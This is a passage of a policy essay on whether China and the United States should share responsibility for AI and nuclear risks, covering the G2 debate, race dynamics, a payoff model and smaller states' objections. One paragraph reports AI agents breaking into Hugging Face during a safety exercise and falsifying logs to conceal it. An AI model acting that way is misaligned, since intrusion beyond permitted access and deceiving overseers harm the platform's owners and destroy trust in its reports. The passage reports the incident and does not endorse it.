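Xue made the case for joint work to an American audience at the end of April 2026, when he joined a public meeting on Capitol Hill by video from China. Senator Bernie Sanders had organised the meeting to discuss existential risk from AI. Tsinghua University I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) gives Xue's answers in full. Three months later, Xue said much less about working with the United States in an interview with People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview into English.

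| | Capitol Hill, April 2026 | People's Daily, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States** | Shares an interest with China in guarding against AI risks | "Little reason to expect more from it" at present |
| **Who should act** | The two countries together, on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols | China above all, whose leadership is "all the more important" |
| **Who leads in AI** | Mostly American and Chinese companies for now, but others may overtake them | Perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models |
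| **Poorer countries** | The two powers should help them together | China helps them, and Chinese companies gain business and ideas |

In Washington, Xue rejected the narrative of a race between the two countries and said, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." According to Tsinghua University I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), he also proposed "safe zones" in which Chinese and American researchers could work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks. In the People's Daily interview, he praised China for taking on responsibilities "commensurate with its technological development" and discussed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had just launched with support from 29 countries.

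The evidence is too thin to conclude that Xue tells foreigners what they want to hear. He could consistently believe in April that China and the United States ought to work together, and in July that the United States was unlikely to do so. He was also asked different questions. Sanders asked how China, the United States and other countries could come together. The interviewer in July, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether any country besides China had done anything comparable, and later suggested that China was already setting the direction in moral principles. Most people would sound different when answering such different questions, especially in a party newspaper. Xue also warned Chinese readers that loss of control was the most worrying kind of AI risk, and said that humanity must keep ultimate control.

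The comparison shows how easily a shared duty can become a national one. In the interview, American inaction became a reason for China to lead, and Xue proposed nothing for the two countries to do together. A Chinese reader would have learned that China was meeting its responsibilities, but little about what duties it might still have or what it should offer Washington.

State newspapers do publish arguments for joint responsibility. In August 2026 Xiao wrote an article for China Daily, whose English edition is aimed at foreigners, and her centre, Tsinghua University's CISS, posted it as *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She contrasted an American vision of AI as a strategic asset with a more generous vision, which she associated with China, of AI as a public good. She still wrote that the two leading AI powers "share a responsibility to cooperate", and listed safety standards, crisis communication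 and risk evaluation as areas for cooperation.

### The G2 label

The American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed a "Group of Two" made up of China and the United States in 2005 (Tang, 2025, *Trump's seemingly offhand reference to a 'G2' hands status to China*). He expected them to become the only economic superpowers and thought that nobody would make progress on world economic problems unless the two countries talked to each other. He didn't mean the pair to replace larger groups or to dictate to other countries.

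The term "G2" became popular with some American officials early in Barack Obama's presidency, but Washington then dropped it. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who worked on Asia for President Joe Biden, told Tang that it was very unpopular in Japan, Australia and India, where people took it to mean that the United States was deferring to China at their expense. Trump revived the term on 30 October 2025, when he announced on social media, minutes before meeting Xi in South Korea, that the G2 would be "convening shortly". Bergsten was pleased but took Trump to mean talks about the world economy, so the revival is weak evidence for Sun's idea that American talk of a G2 reflects a sense of shared responsibility for global risks.

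China's first reply avoided the term but accepted joint responsibility. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated Xi's statement to Trump that the two countries can jointly shoulder their responsibility as major countries, according to People's Daily's *China and US should engage in positive interactions* (2025). Tang reports that Guo also promised in the same briefing to keep working for a "multipolar world", one with several centres of power.

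On 8 March 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi whether a model of joint responsibility could prevent confrontation and reassure the world about China's rise. Wang said that China did not accept "the logic of major power co-governance", as CNA's *China rejects 'major power co-governance', warns against bypassing UN* reports. According to the official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi* (2026), he noted that the world has more than 190 countries. In the same answer, however, he made two points that form most of the argument for joint responsibility. He said that major countries have more resources and should "shoulder more responsibilities". He also warned that conflict between China and the United States "could drag the whole world down", as Business Standard's *China spurns G2 global co-governance, says world needs collective efforts* reports.

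Beijing has several reasons to refuse the "G2" label. It presents itself as the defender of equality among states, which it could hardly keep doing as half of a G2. The arrangement would alarm its neighbours, and Russia would probably dislike being left out. Chinese officials may also remember the US call for China to become a "responsible stakeholder" and expect Washington to use a G2 to assign them duties. And the label no longer offers much that Beijing lacks. It once promised equal standing with the United States, but Xi met Trump three times in 2026 without it. Burack (2025), in *Why China Rejects Trump's 'G2'*, points out that Xi had earlier sought to share global power with the United States, so the refusal looks more like a judgement about present advantages and disadvantages than a fixed principle.

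Beijing prefers to speak of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which the two governments agreed to build in May 2026 and which Wang described as a positive stability with cooperation as its mainstay, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026). Specialists in nuclear weapons use "strategic stability" for a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to fear a first strike. In Beijing's phrase, it covers the whole relationship, including trade and drugs. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, and Xi called for coordination on the safety risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

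On the same day in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit. Xi told the others that major powers should set an example by working together on global challenges, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear risk, energy and reform of the United Nations, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. "Co-governance" would seem to add little except regular meetings, since the three states can already take a common position on how an international court should behave.

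Some in China avoid the term G2, but Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, said in July 2026 that a G2 already existed in fact and that a formal one could offer a "structural guarantee" of world peace (Orange Wang, *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*, 2026). Zhao Minghao, a Chinese scholar whom Tang quotes, took Trump's G2 to mean more communication, not joint rule of the world. Kishore Mahbubani and Li Li ask for coordination and leadership, "not co-hegemony", in The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026).

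### The case from outside Beijing

Advocates elsewhere reach the same conclusion with less concern for status and more for the technology. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, is the most specific. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, worries about AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, particularly in the armed forces of two rivals. He makes three proposals:

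- The governments would set up a committee of officials and independent experts to agree on warning signs, such as systems that seek power or act against people, and on tests for them. Scientists would get a safe way to share worrying results, including results from companies that keep their models secret.
- The two countries would track and disable dangerous AI agents that extremist groups or other third parties had built.
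- Universities on both sides would work together openly to give the public a calmer account of the risks.

Wong calls these proposals low-hanging fruit. That description fits the university proposal, but the committee would need the world's most competitive companies to reveal to officials from the rival country what their best models can do. Help against third parties is more promising than it may look, because neither government wants an extremist group to have such a weapon, and each could warn the other of such a threat without exposing its own systems.

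Anyone who proposes joint responsibility has to answer the suspicion that China is not interested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of catastrophe from AI more capable than humans, collected evidence against this suspicion in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo quotes Xi calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", and a Chinese ambassador asking that people keep the ability to press a stop button. It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang comparing reckless competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores, and lists Chinese scientists who have warned of human extinction.

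These quotations refute the claim that China's leaders never raise the subject, but they don't show what China would give up. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and none that it found commits China to a limit that an outsider could check. Most of the officials were also asking for something other than joint responsibility with Washington. Ding spoke of talks under the United Nations, and the foreign ministry spoke of an international institution within the UN framework. The clearest exception is Xi's agreement with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

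The case has changed little since early 2024, which should worry its supporters. In February of that year, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an organisation that promotes cooperation on AI safety, wrote in The Diplomat that China had "the desire, foundation, and expertise" to help. Their article was titled *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*. China and the United States had just signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks with 26 other parties, Xi and Biden had agreed to government talks on AI, and the three writers saw a critical window of opportunity. They hoped that 2024 would bring agreement on joint safety measures, possibly including when developers should slow down or pause. They also wanted governments to compare their domestic rules, fund safety research together and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries.

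More than two years later, Xiao, Xue and Wong were asking for much the same thing. The subject returned in May 2026, largely as a fresh start, when Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks between their governments, now the US-China AI dialogue. The shared interest that all these writers point to existed throughout the delay, so while it may be a good reason to cooperate, it has not been enough to make the two governments do so.

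### How much, and who checks?

Sun's "commensurate with their capabilities", like the white paper's "commensurate with their status", doesn't specify how much responsibility a country has. No one has specified whether capability means total wealth, wealth per person, warheads or computing power, so a government can choose whichever suits it. The Korea Times reports that China rejects three-way nuclear reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. This is a reasonable use of the formula, since less capability means a smaller duty. But an American official could reply that capability also includes the means to build many more warheads, and the formula provides no way to decide which of them is right.

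Sun's phrase covers only remedial responsibility, the duty to help, and not responsibility for creating the danger. This distinction hardly matters for advanced AI, because China and the United States are both the countries best placed to reduce the risk and the ones producing most of it. It matters a great deal for climate change, where poorer countries have good reason to ask about past emissions as well as present means.

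These writers also do not say who would judge whether China and the United States are each contributing enough. Sun relies on the expectations of other states, which can complain but cannot force either country to do more. In practice Beijing and Washington would assess each other, and each would have a strong incentive to find the other's contribution too small.

The lack of verification is a more immediate danger to the plan. If both governments quietly asked their companies to hold back models that could help someone build a biological weapon, neither could see inside the other's laboratories, and both would hear rumours. Each would visibly lose business for a benefit it couldn't confirm. Such an arrangement could hold for a while if the leaders got on well, then collapse after a leak or an election. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, presumably to reassure him, that there would never be a problem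 "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They met amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

The three powers' declaration has the same weakness, since it promises a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a deadline or format. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* suggests judging the talks by whether they lead to limits that others can verify. The Korea Times reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

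Supporters can answer much of this objection. Xiao chose her measures partly because they need little trust. A government that warns its rival about a runaway AI system loses almost nothing if the rival never does the same, and a crisis line does no harm if the other side doesn't answer. Verification matters most when one side would suffer badly from the other's cheating, and most of the proposals avoid that situation.

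Leaving the size of the duty unspecified matters less once the duty is a list of tasks. Nobody needs to calculate China's total capability to check whether it reported an accident or sent experts to a joint test. Wong's committee would go further. If both governments accepted the same warning signs, either could ask why the other had allowed a model that showed them. Other states could join in, as Sun wants for nuclear weapons. Outsiders would still have no power to enforce anything, but they could ask about specific commitments.

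There is also a case for patience. According to Xiao, the Track 2 talks have covered basic matters such as what each side means by its terms, and negotiators could not write or verify a limit without that work. Progress has been slow. The Tsinghua and Brookings experts began talks in 2019, and by 2026 their governments were still setting up a dialogue.

These answers are convincing for warnings, emergencies and shared research. They are much weaker for the measures that might reduce the danger most, such as delaying a powerful AI system or giving up a class of weapon, because a country that holds back alone may fall behind a rival that does not. Herz's point about fear gives both governments a reason to keep talking, but neither can use it to judge when it would be safe to stop building.

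## The case for treating the other side as a rival first

People who put rivalry first mostly accept that China and the United States share the great dangers. But they think a government that cannot check its rival's promises should build up its own strength before relying on those promises, and they often see the rival as a large part of the danger. American writers have made this argument at length, mainly about AI. Chinese writers make it too, but in a more scattered way, and much of what they write concerns American motives.

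### The American case

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early version of the argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They began with Chernobyl, where a badly designed reactor at an obscure Soviet power station caused the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War, even though the superpowers were building enough weapons to end the world. Officials then mishandled the response. Drexel and Kelley feared that AI would go wrong in China in much the same way.

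In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that about four in five people in China were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. She was less concerned about the optimism than about its causes, especially what she called "state-induced disaster amnesia", in which the authorities suppress news of accidents, so nobody learns from them. The authorities had harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm about HIV in donated blood in the 1990s, SARS and Covid-19. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, a treaty with China won't remove the danger, because the Chinese officials who signed it may hear of an accident too late.

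The evidence on secrecy is strong, but the claim that AI accidents are most likely in China looks weaker now than it did in 2023. The best-known accident of 2026 was American. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA. But OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and a Chinese company might not have been free to do the same.

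Agreements on AI would also be hard to verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against racing but concedes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy, so satellites can't photograph it as they can a missile silo. Drexel said in 2023 that nobody should expect China to keep to international norms on AI without solid verification. He wanted the United States to monitor dangerous work in Chinese laboratories itself, as it already did with some of China's biological, nuclear and space activities. Kelley thought norms were worth having anyway, because they give other countries a standard to hold China to.

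The American case also includes a complaint about how Beijing negotiates. Washington wanted to keep climate talks separate from disputes such as Taiwan, but Beijing insisted on linking them. According to Drexel, Chinese leaders knew how much the Biden administration cared about the climate and wanted to use this as leverage. Beijing later broke off arms-control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Governments routinely link issues, and Washington does too, but the complaint points to a weakness in the case for joint responsibility, because the country that worries more about a shared danger may have to make concessions just to get the other to discuss it.

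Drexel developed the argument further in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He accepts that the dangers demand cooperation between the superpowers but sees little chance of it. He rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI "medium-low", the best rating among the four areas he covers. The others are the conduct of war, state power and the ethics of genetic engineering. If the two countries were nearly equal and China would not cooperate, he expects each would lower its standards to keep up with the other. He therefore argues that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can.

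He also sees exporting American AI as a kind of safety policy. He thinks the greatest danger is China's weak safety culture, which persists despite the government's regulations, so getting other countries to use American AI instead of Chinese AI might do more good than a limited agreement with Beijing. He adds that American warnings about extinction put off poorer countries, which suspect that safety rules will hold them back, and that China has gained from this. He would still continue diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety.

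This is a serious argument, but it depends on how the leading country uses its lead. A country two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be ahead, but it might use that time to extend its lead instead, particularly if its companies are competing with one another. Drexel acknowledges the fear that racing will make AI less safe, but replies that the race has already begun and that nobody has a better alternative.

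American officials often make the simpler argument that restraint would give China the lead. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump, who opposes global AI rules, has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When Senator Sanders met with Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* includes Bessent's remark and also cites a report that he would lead possible talks with China on AI.

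The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used the same reasoning to oppose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. It noted that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it leaves open whether both countries could stop together.

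In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold further talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said this might be close to the most their relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any negotiation. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

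American advocates of rivalry disagree about what there is to win. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most mental work, would gain lasting dominance. They therefore tried to deny China advanced chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought winning meant getting the world to use American technology, and preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If Krishnan is right, neither country is about to gain lasting dominance, and a temporary limit on the most dangerous systems would mean giving up much less than the Biden officials feared.

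### The Chinese case

The Chinese case rests on two suspicions. One is that Americans use talk of catastrophe to hold back a country that is still catching up, as Ma Zhengang thought they did with talk of "responsibility". Any late developer has reason to worry about limits, because capping warheads or computing power at present levels keeps the leader ahead.

Some of the best evidence for this suspicion comes from Americans. When Webster asked how to limit the dangers of Chinese AI, Drexel recommended restricting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities and called the chip controls a step in that direction. The Biden administration imposed those controls in October 2022, and several officials who knew one another from earlier posts did key work on them. One of the officials, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford, according to Transformer.

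Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, went further in a 2024 essay that Transformer summarises. He described an alliance that would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face a superior military. Amodei may well be sincere about both safety and democracy, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the essay that American concern about AI comes with a plan to defeat China.

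The other suspicion is that Washington won't keep its promises, and Beijing can cite plenty of examples. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was also a party, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It has also left the Paris Agreement twice. Even an American president who makes a promise in good faith cannot bind the next president. The Chinese fear that the United States will openly break an agreement after an election, whereas Americans fear that China could break one without their finding out.

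Beijing also worries that agreements meant only to prevent accidents could make it safer for American forces to take risks near China. On this view, some danger is useful because it makes the stronger side careful. Western nuclear deterrence relies on a similar argument.

Chinese writers can also put rivalry first without mentioning containment. Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to government officials, treats AI as a contest for markets. The subtitle of Di's *China's AI Strategy* borrows Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside. Di calls for a "land-grabbing mentality" towards the countries in between, where China should secure its market share at the lowest possible cost, even at a loss. Sacks and Drexel want much the same for American companies. All three would judge success largely by whose technology other countries use,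 which does not measure whether the technology is safe.

### A numerical illustration

The arguments on both sides can be reduced to a simple game in which two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain a dangerous programme or race ahead with it. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets the prize for racing alone |
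| **A races** | A gets the prize for racing alone, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Suppose the prize for racing alone is 3, and A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*. A can expect 4*p* if it restrains and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it races. A should therefore restrain if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which is true when it thinks B is more than 2/3 likely to restrain.

Now suppose the prize is 5. Racing gives A 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is always more than the 4*p* from restraint, because a probability can't be greater than 1, so A should race even if it is certain that B will restrain. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4. Enough trust can make restraint worthwhile only if the prize is below 4.

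Detection can change this. If the prize is still 5 but a state that restrains has a 2/3 chance of catching the other cheating in time, after which both get 2, a state that cheats can expect 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5 = 3. A state that restrains while the other cheats can expect 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, up from 0. Restraint gives A 4*p* + 4/3(1 − *p*) and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 0.4.

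The cheat's expected payoff is 3, as in the first case, but A needs much less trust in B because detection also protects the state that keeps its word. Inspections are therefore useful even when they deter nobody, though they have to be fairly reliable. With these numbers, if the chance of detection falls to 1/2, A again needs to be more than 2/3 sure that B will keep its word, and if it falls to 1/3 or below, restraint is never the better choice for A.

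People who disagree about rivalry can accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how large the prize is and how likely cheating is to be caught. Anyone who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world thinks the prize is very large. A critique in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suggests it is smaller, arguing that the AI race has no finish line and that others rapidly copy what the leader knows. The same two governments could also be in a different game for each risk. An extra hundred warheads may be worth little to a country that can already destroy its enemy, while a decisive lead in AI, if one is possible, might be worth a great deal.

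Roussel and colleagues work out a more detailed version in a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed. Two states either race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad it would be to lose control. Unlike a military defeat, a loss of control harms the winner as well, so the cost can be greater than anything there is to win. The model has four possible outcomes:

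- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than defeat.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other.
- The leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

Drexel also thinks that near-equality is dangerous, and the last outcome is what American opponents of restraint fear. But a lead does not guarantee safety, and governments would pause out of self-interest if they became frightened enough of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, but admit that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. They also note that a lack of verification could prevent a pause even if both states wanted one.

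A large prize also makes the race itself more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. A government that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage might attack first. In the game, these risks lower the value of a mutual race, but they change the best choice only if that value falls below 0, the value of losing alone. A state that expected its rival to race would then do better to hold back. Very few politicians would say in public that they would rather lose the race than have both countries run it, though this is probably the right preference for a technology that might kill everyone.

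### Whether talk of a race creates one

Advocates of rivalry assume that the other side is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, has long warned that assuming a race can help to cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also recognised that the talk reflected real changes, since China and other states had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

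Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The game shows how acting on that story could make it true. If American leaders say they intend to win at all costs, Chinese leaders will lower their estimate of *p*, the chance that the United States will restrain itself. Once that estimate falls below the threshold, racing becomes China's best choice, and the Americans can cite its behaviour as proof that they were right.

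A Transformer article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote lists evidence that China's government is not racing towards AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state effort would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of the companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

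This evidence counts heavily against the claim that Beijing is already running a secret crash programme, but it is less reassuring about the future. Alibaba's $53 billion plan is large, and a government that values AI mainly for its economic uses could change its mind quickly if an American company came close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose.

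Critics also point to the motives of those who talk about a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that many of them stand to gain from investments or looser regulation, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch. Such motives are a good reason to check these claims carefully. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and most of the arguments about Chinese secrecy and verification don't depend on who makes them.

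Talk of a race has also made things harder for people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in the opening of its 2025 AI plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. This is only one anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, because an official in either country who proposes slowing down will have to explain why the rival won't take advantage.

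### China as an "existential threat"

The strongest rhetoric about the AI race calls China an "existential threat". That phrase usually refers to the survival of a country or a political system, while "existential risk" refers to the survival of humanity. Some technology executives and investors blur the two. Marc Andreessen, an American investor, wrote that the greatest single risk of AI was that China would win global dominance, and he used this to argue against safety regulation. On this view, any rule that slows American companies increases the danger.

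If AI allowed one government to rule the world permanently, humanity could lose most of its potential without dying out, which would count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definition. Someone who fears that a victorious Chinese Communist Party would do this is therefore worried about an existential catastrophe in this sense, but they would have to show that such control is technically possible, that China's leaders would seek it and that it could last. The argument also applies to any other government that gained such power first. Chinese leaders have reasons to fear permanent American dominance, especially when prominent Americans describe AI as a way to make other countries change their political systems.

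Some of the rhetoric has little to do with assessing risk. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, connects talk of an AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". If Americans come to see the Chinese as a hostile civilisation, no change in Beijing's policy could reassure them, so Beijing would have less reason to make one.

Gittings objects more broadly that such hostility weakens cooperation on shared dangers. He calls this a much greater threat than any that either side sees in the other, but he says so at the end of a short research note without trying to prove it. An advocate of rivalry would reply that the hostility has causes, such as Taiwan and the secrecy of the Chinese state, which kinder language won't remove. Governments can also cooperate while regarding each other as mortal enemies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did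 during the Cold War when they limited their nuclear arsenals and worked together to eradicate smallpox.

Those examples show that Gittings's obstacle can be overcome, but it may still be large. Even an easy and useful measure, such as sharing the results of a safety test, needs officials who are willing to defend it. That is much harder if their own government has told the public that the country receiving the results threatens the nation's existence.

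## The case against leaving the matter to the great powers

The cases for joint responsibility and for rivalry both leave the main decisions to Beijing and Washington. Many smaller states, disarmament campaigners and some scholars object that people who would suffer from a catastrophe should have a say in the rules meant to prevent it. Soot from a nuclear war between other countries, for example, could ruin harvests in Malawi or Paraguay, whose governments have no part in nuclear planning.

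Critics also see a conflict of interest, because a state that owns a dangerous technology will tend to prefer rules that stop others from getting it but leave its own stock alone. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty see it this way, since it forbids them nuclear weapons but commits the five recognised nuclear powers only to negotiate on disarmament. Great powers can also block new rules by showing no interest in them. Rhodes and Kemp found that great-power disinterest marked the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and that the talks had achieved nothing. Campaigners tried to make up for this disinterest through the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

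Cooperation among the great powers doesn't remove the worry. After the Shenzhen summit and its criticism of the International Criminal Court, Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a London think tank, said that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026).

The argument depends only on the claim that governments that control a source of danger judge it poorly when they judge it alone. It doesn't require small states to be impartial. Some of them sell uranium, and others rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

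### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the furthest smaller states have gone in acting on this view. Austria, Mexico, South Africa and other governments pushed for it together with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. They had lost patience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they answered the nuclear powers' arguments about deterrence by pointing to what a nuclear explosion does to people.

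In July 2017, at a UN conference in New York, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and by late 2025 more than 70 states had joined. Members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its weapons, or before doing so if it accepts a plan with a deadline for destroying them. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing, which matters to Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of tests.

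All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. In October 2018 the P5 issued a joint statement opposing it. They said the treaty contradicted and might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ignored the state of international security, and would not eliminate a single weapon. They also said they would not sign it, and denied that it set any new standard or norm.

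China joined this statement although it says it wants the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. When the General Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations on the treaty, China abstained, while the other four voted against. Its foreign ministry said in March 2017 that China shared the goal but wanted to reach it step by step, by consensus and in the existing disarmament forums. Since 2018, however, China has voted against the Assembly's yearly resolutions supporting the treaty.

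China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons before them would leave it exposed. It can therefore consistently want everyone to disarm while refusing to sign. But this doesn't explain why China joined four other nuclear powers in denying that the treaty created any norm. Most of the world's governments wrote the treaty at the UN, with one vote each, which is the procedure Chinese officials ask for in the Global Governance Initiative.

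Insisting on consensus also gives nuclear-armed states a veto over the law on nuclear weapons. China objects when a small group of countries claims that kind of control in other fields.

One later vote counts in China's favour. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed an independent scientific panel to study how nuclear war would harm climate, farming and health around the world. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. China voted for it, so it was willing to let outsiders describe the danger from nuclear weapons, including its own, though that is much easier than letting them write the rules.

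### China as a voice of the Global South

Chinese officials don't accept that criticism of great powers applies to China in the usual way. They place it in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and say that China speaks up for countries the West ignores. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily complains in its commentary *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance.

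The complaint is fair, and many governments want China's help with it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a group at the UN, co-chaired by China and Zambia, that promotes AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. It has eighty members, including some UN bodies. China can claim a real following here, though joining such a group requires almost nothing of a government.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a risk. A scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that defining AI risk has become a contest for power. Americans stress existential risks from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, where they have long experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a global public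 good and says that a few nations should not monopolise it. The scholar treats the Chinese position as a strategic narrative too, and would prefer competing systems of governance to a single agreement.

That is a helpful account of how governments talk, but it can be taken too far. If an AI system can help someone make a virus, it can do so whichever country first drew attention to the problem. Competing systems of governance also deal poorly with a danger that crosses borders, because the laxest could expose everyone to it.

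Many poorer countries put access first. In an interview with Xue Lan (translated into English by Pekingnology), the People's Daily interviewer suggested that these countries' main concern might be getting AI and not falling behind. The interviewer mentioned an Ethiopian representative who valued Chinese AI because it worked in Amharic, a language the interviewer said more than 100 million people use. Such priorities help explain why, as Drexel noted, American warnings about extinction put off poorer countries.

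But China is much better at meeting other countries' demand for access than their demand for a say. It can supply cheap models, training and equipment. Xue expects other countries to innovate by applying the large models, but he says much less about how they might restrain those who build them.

China's claim to speak for the Global South is weak on nuclear weapons. Most members of the treaty prohibiting them are developing countries, and they have asked China to join, which it refuses to do. They include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Malaysia, South Africa and Vietnam. All six have also signed up to China's new AI organisation, so they are hardly hostile to Beijing.

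### The World AI Cooperation Organization

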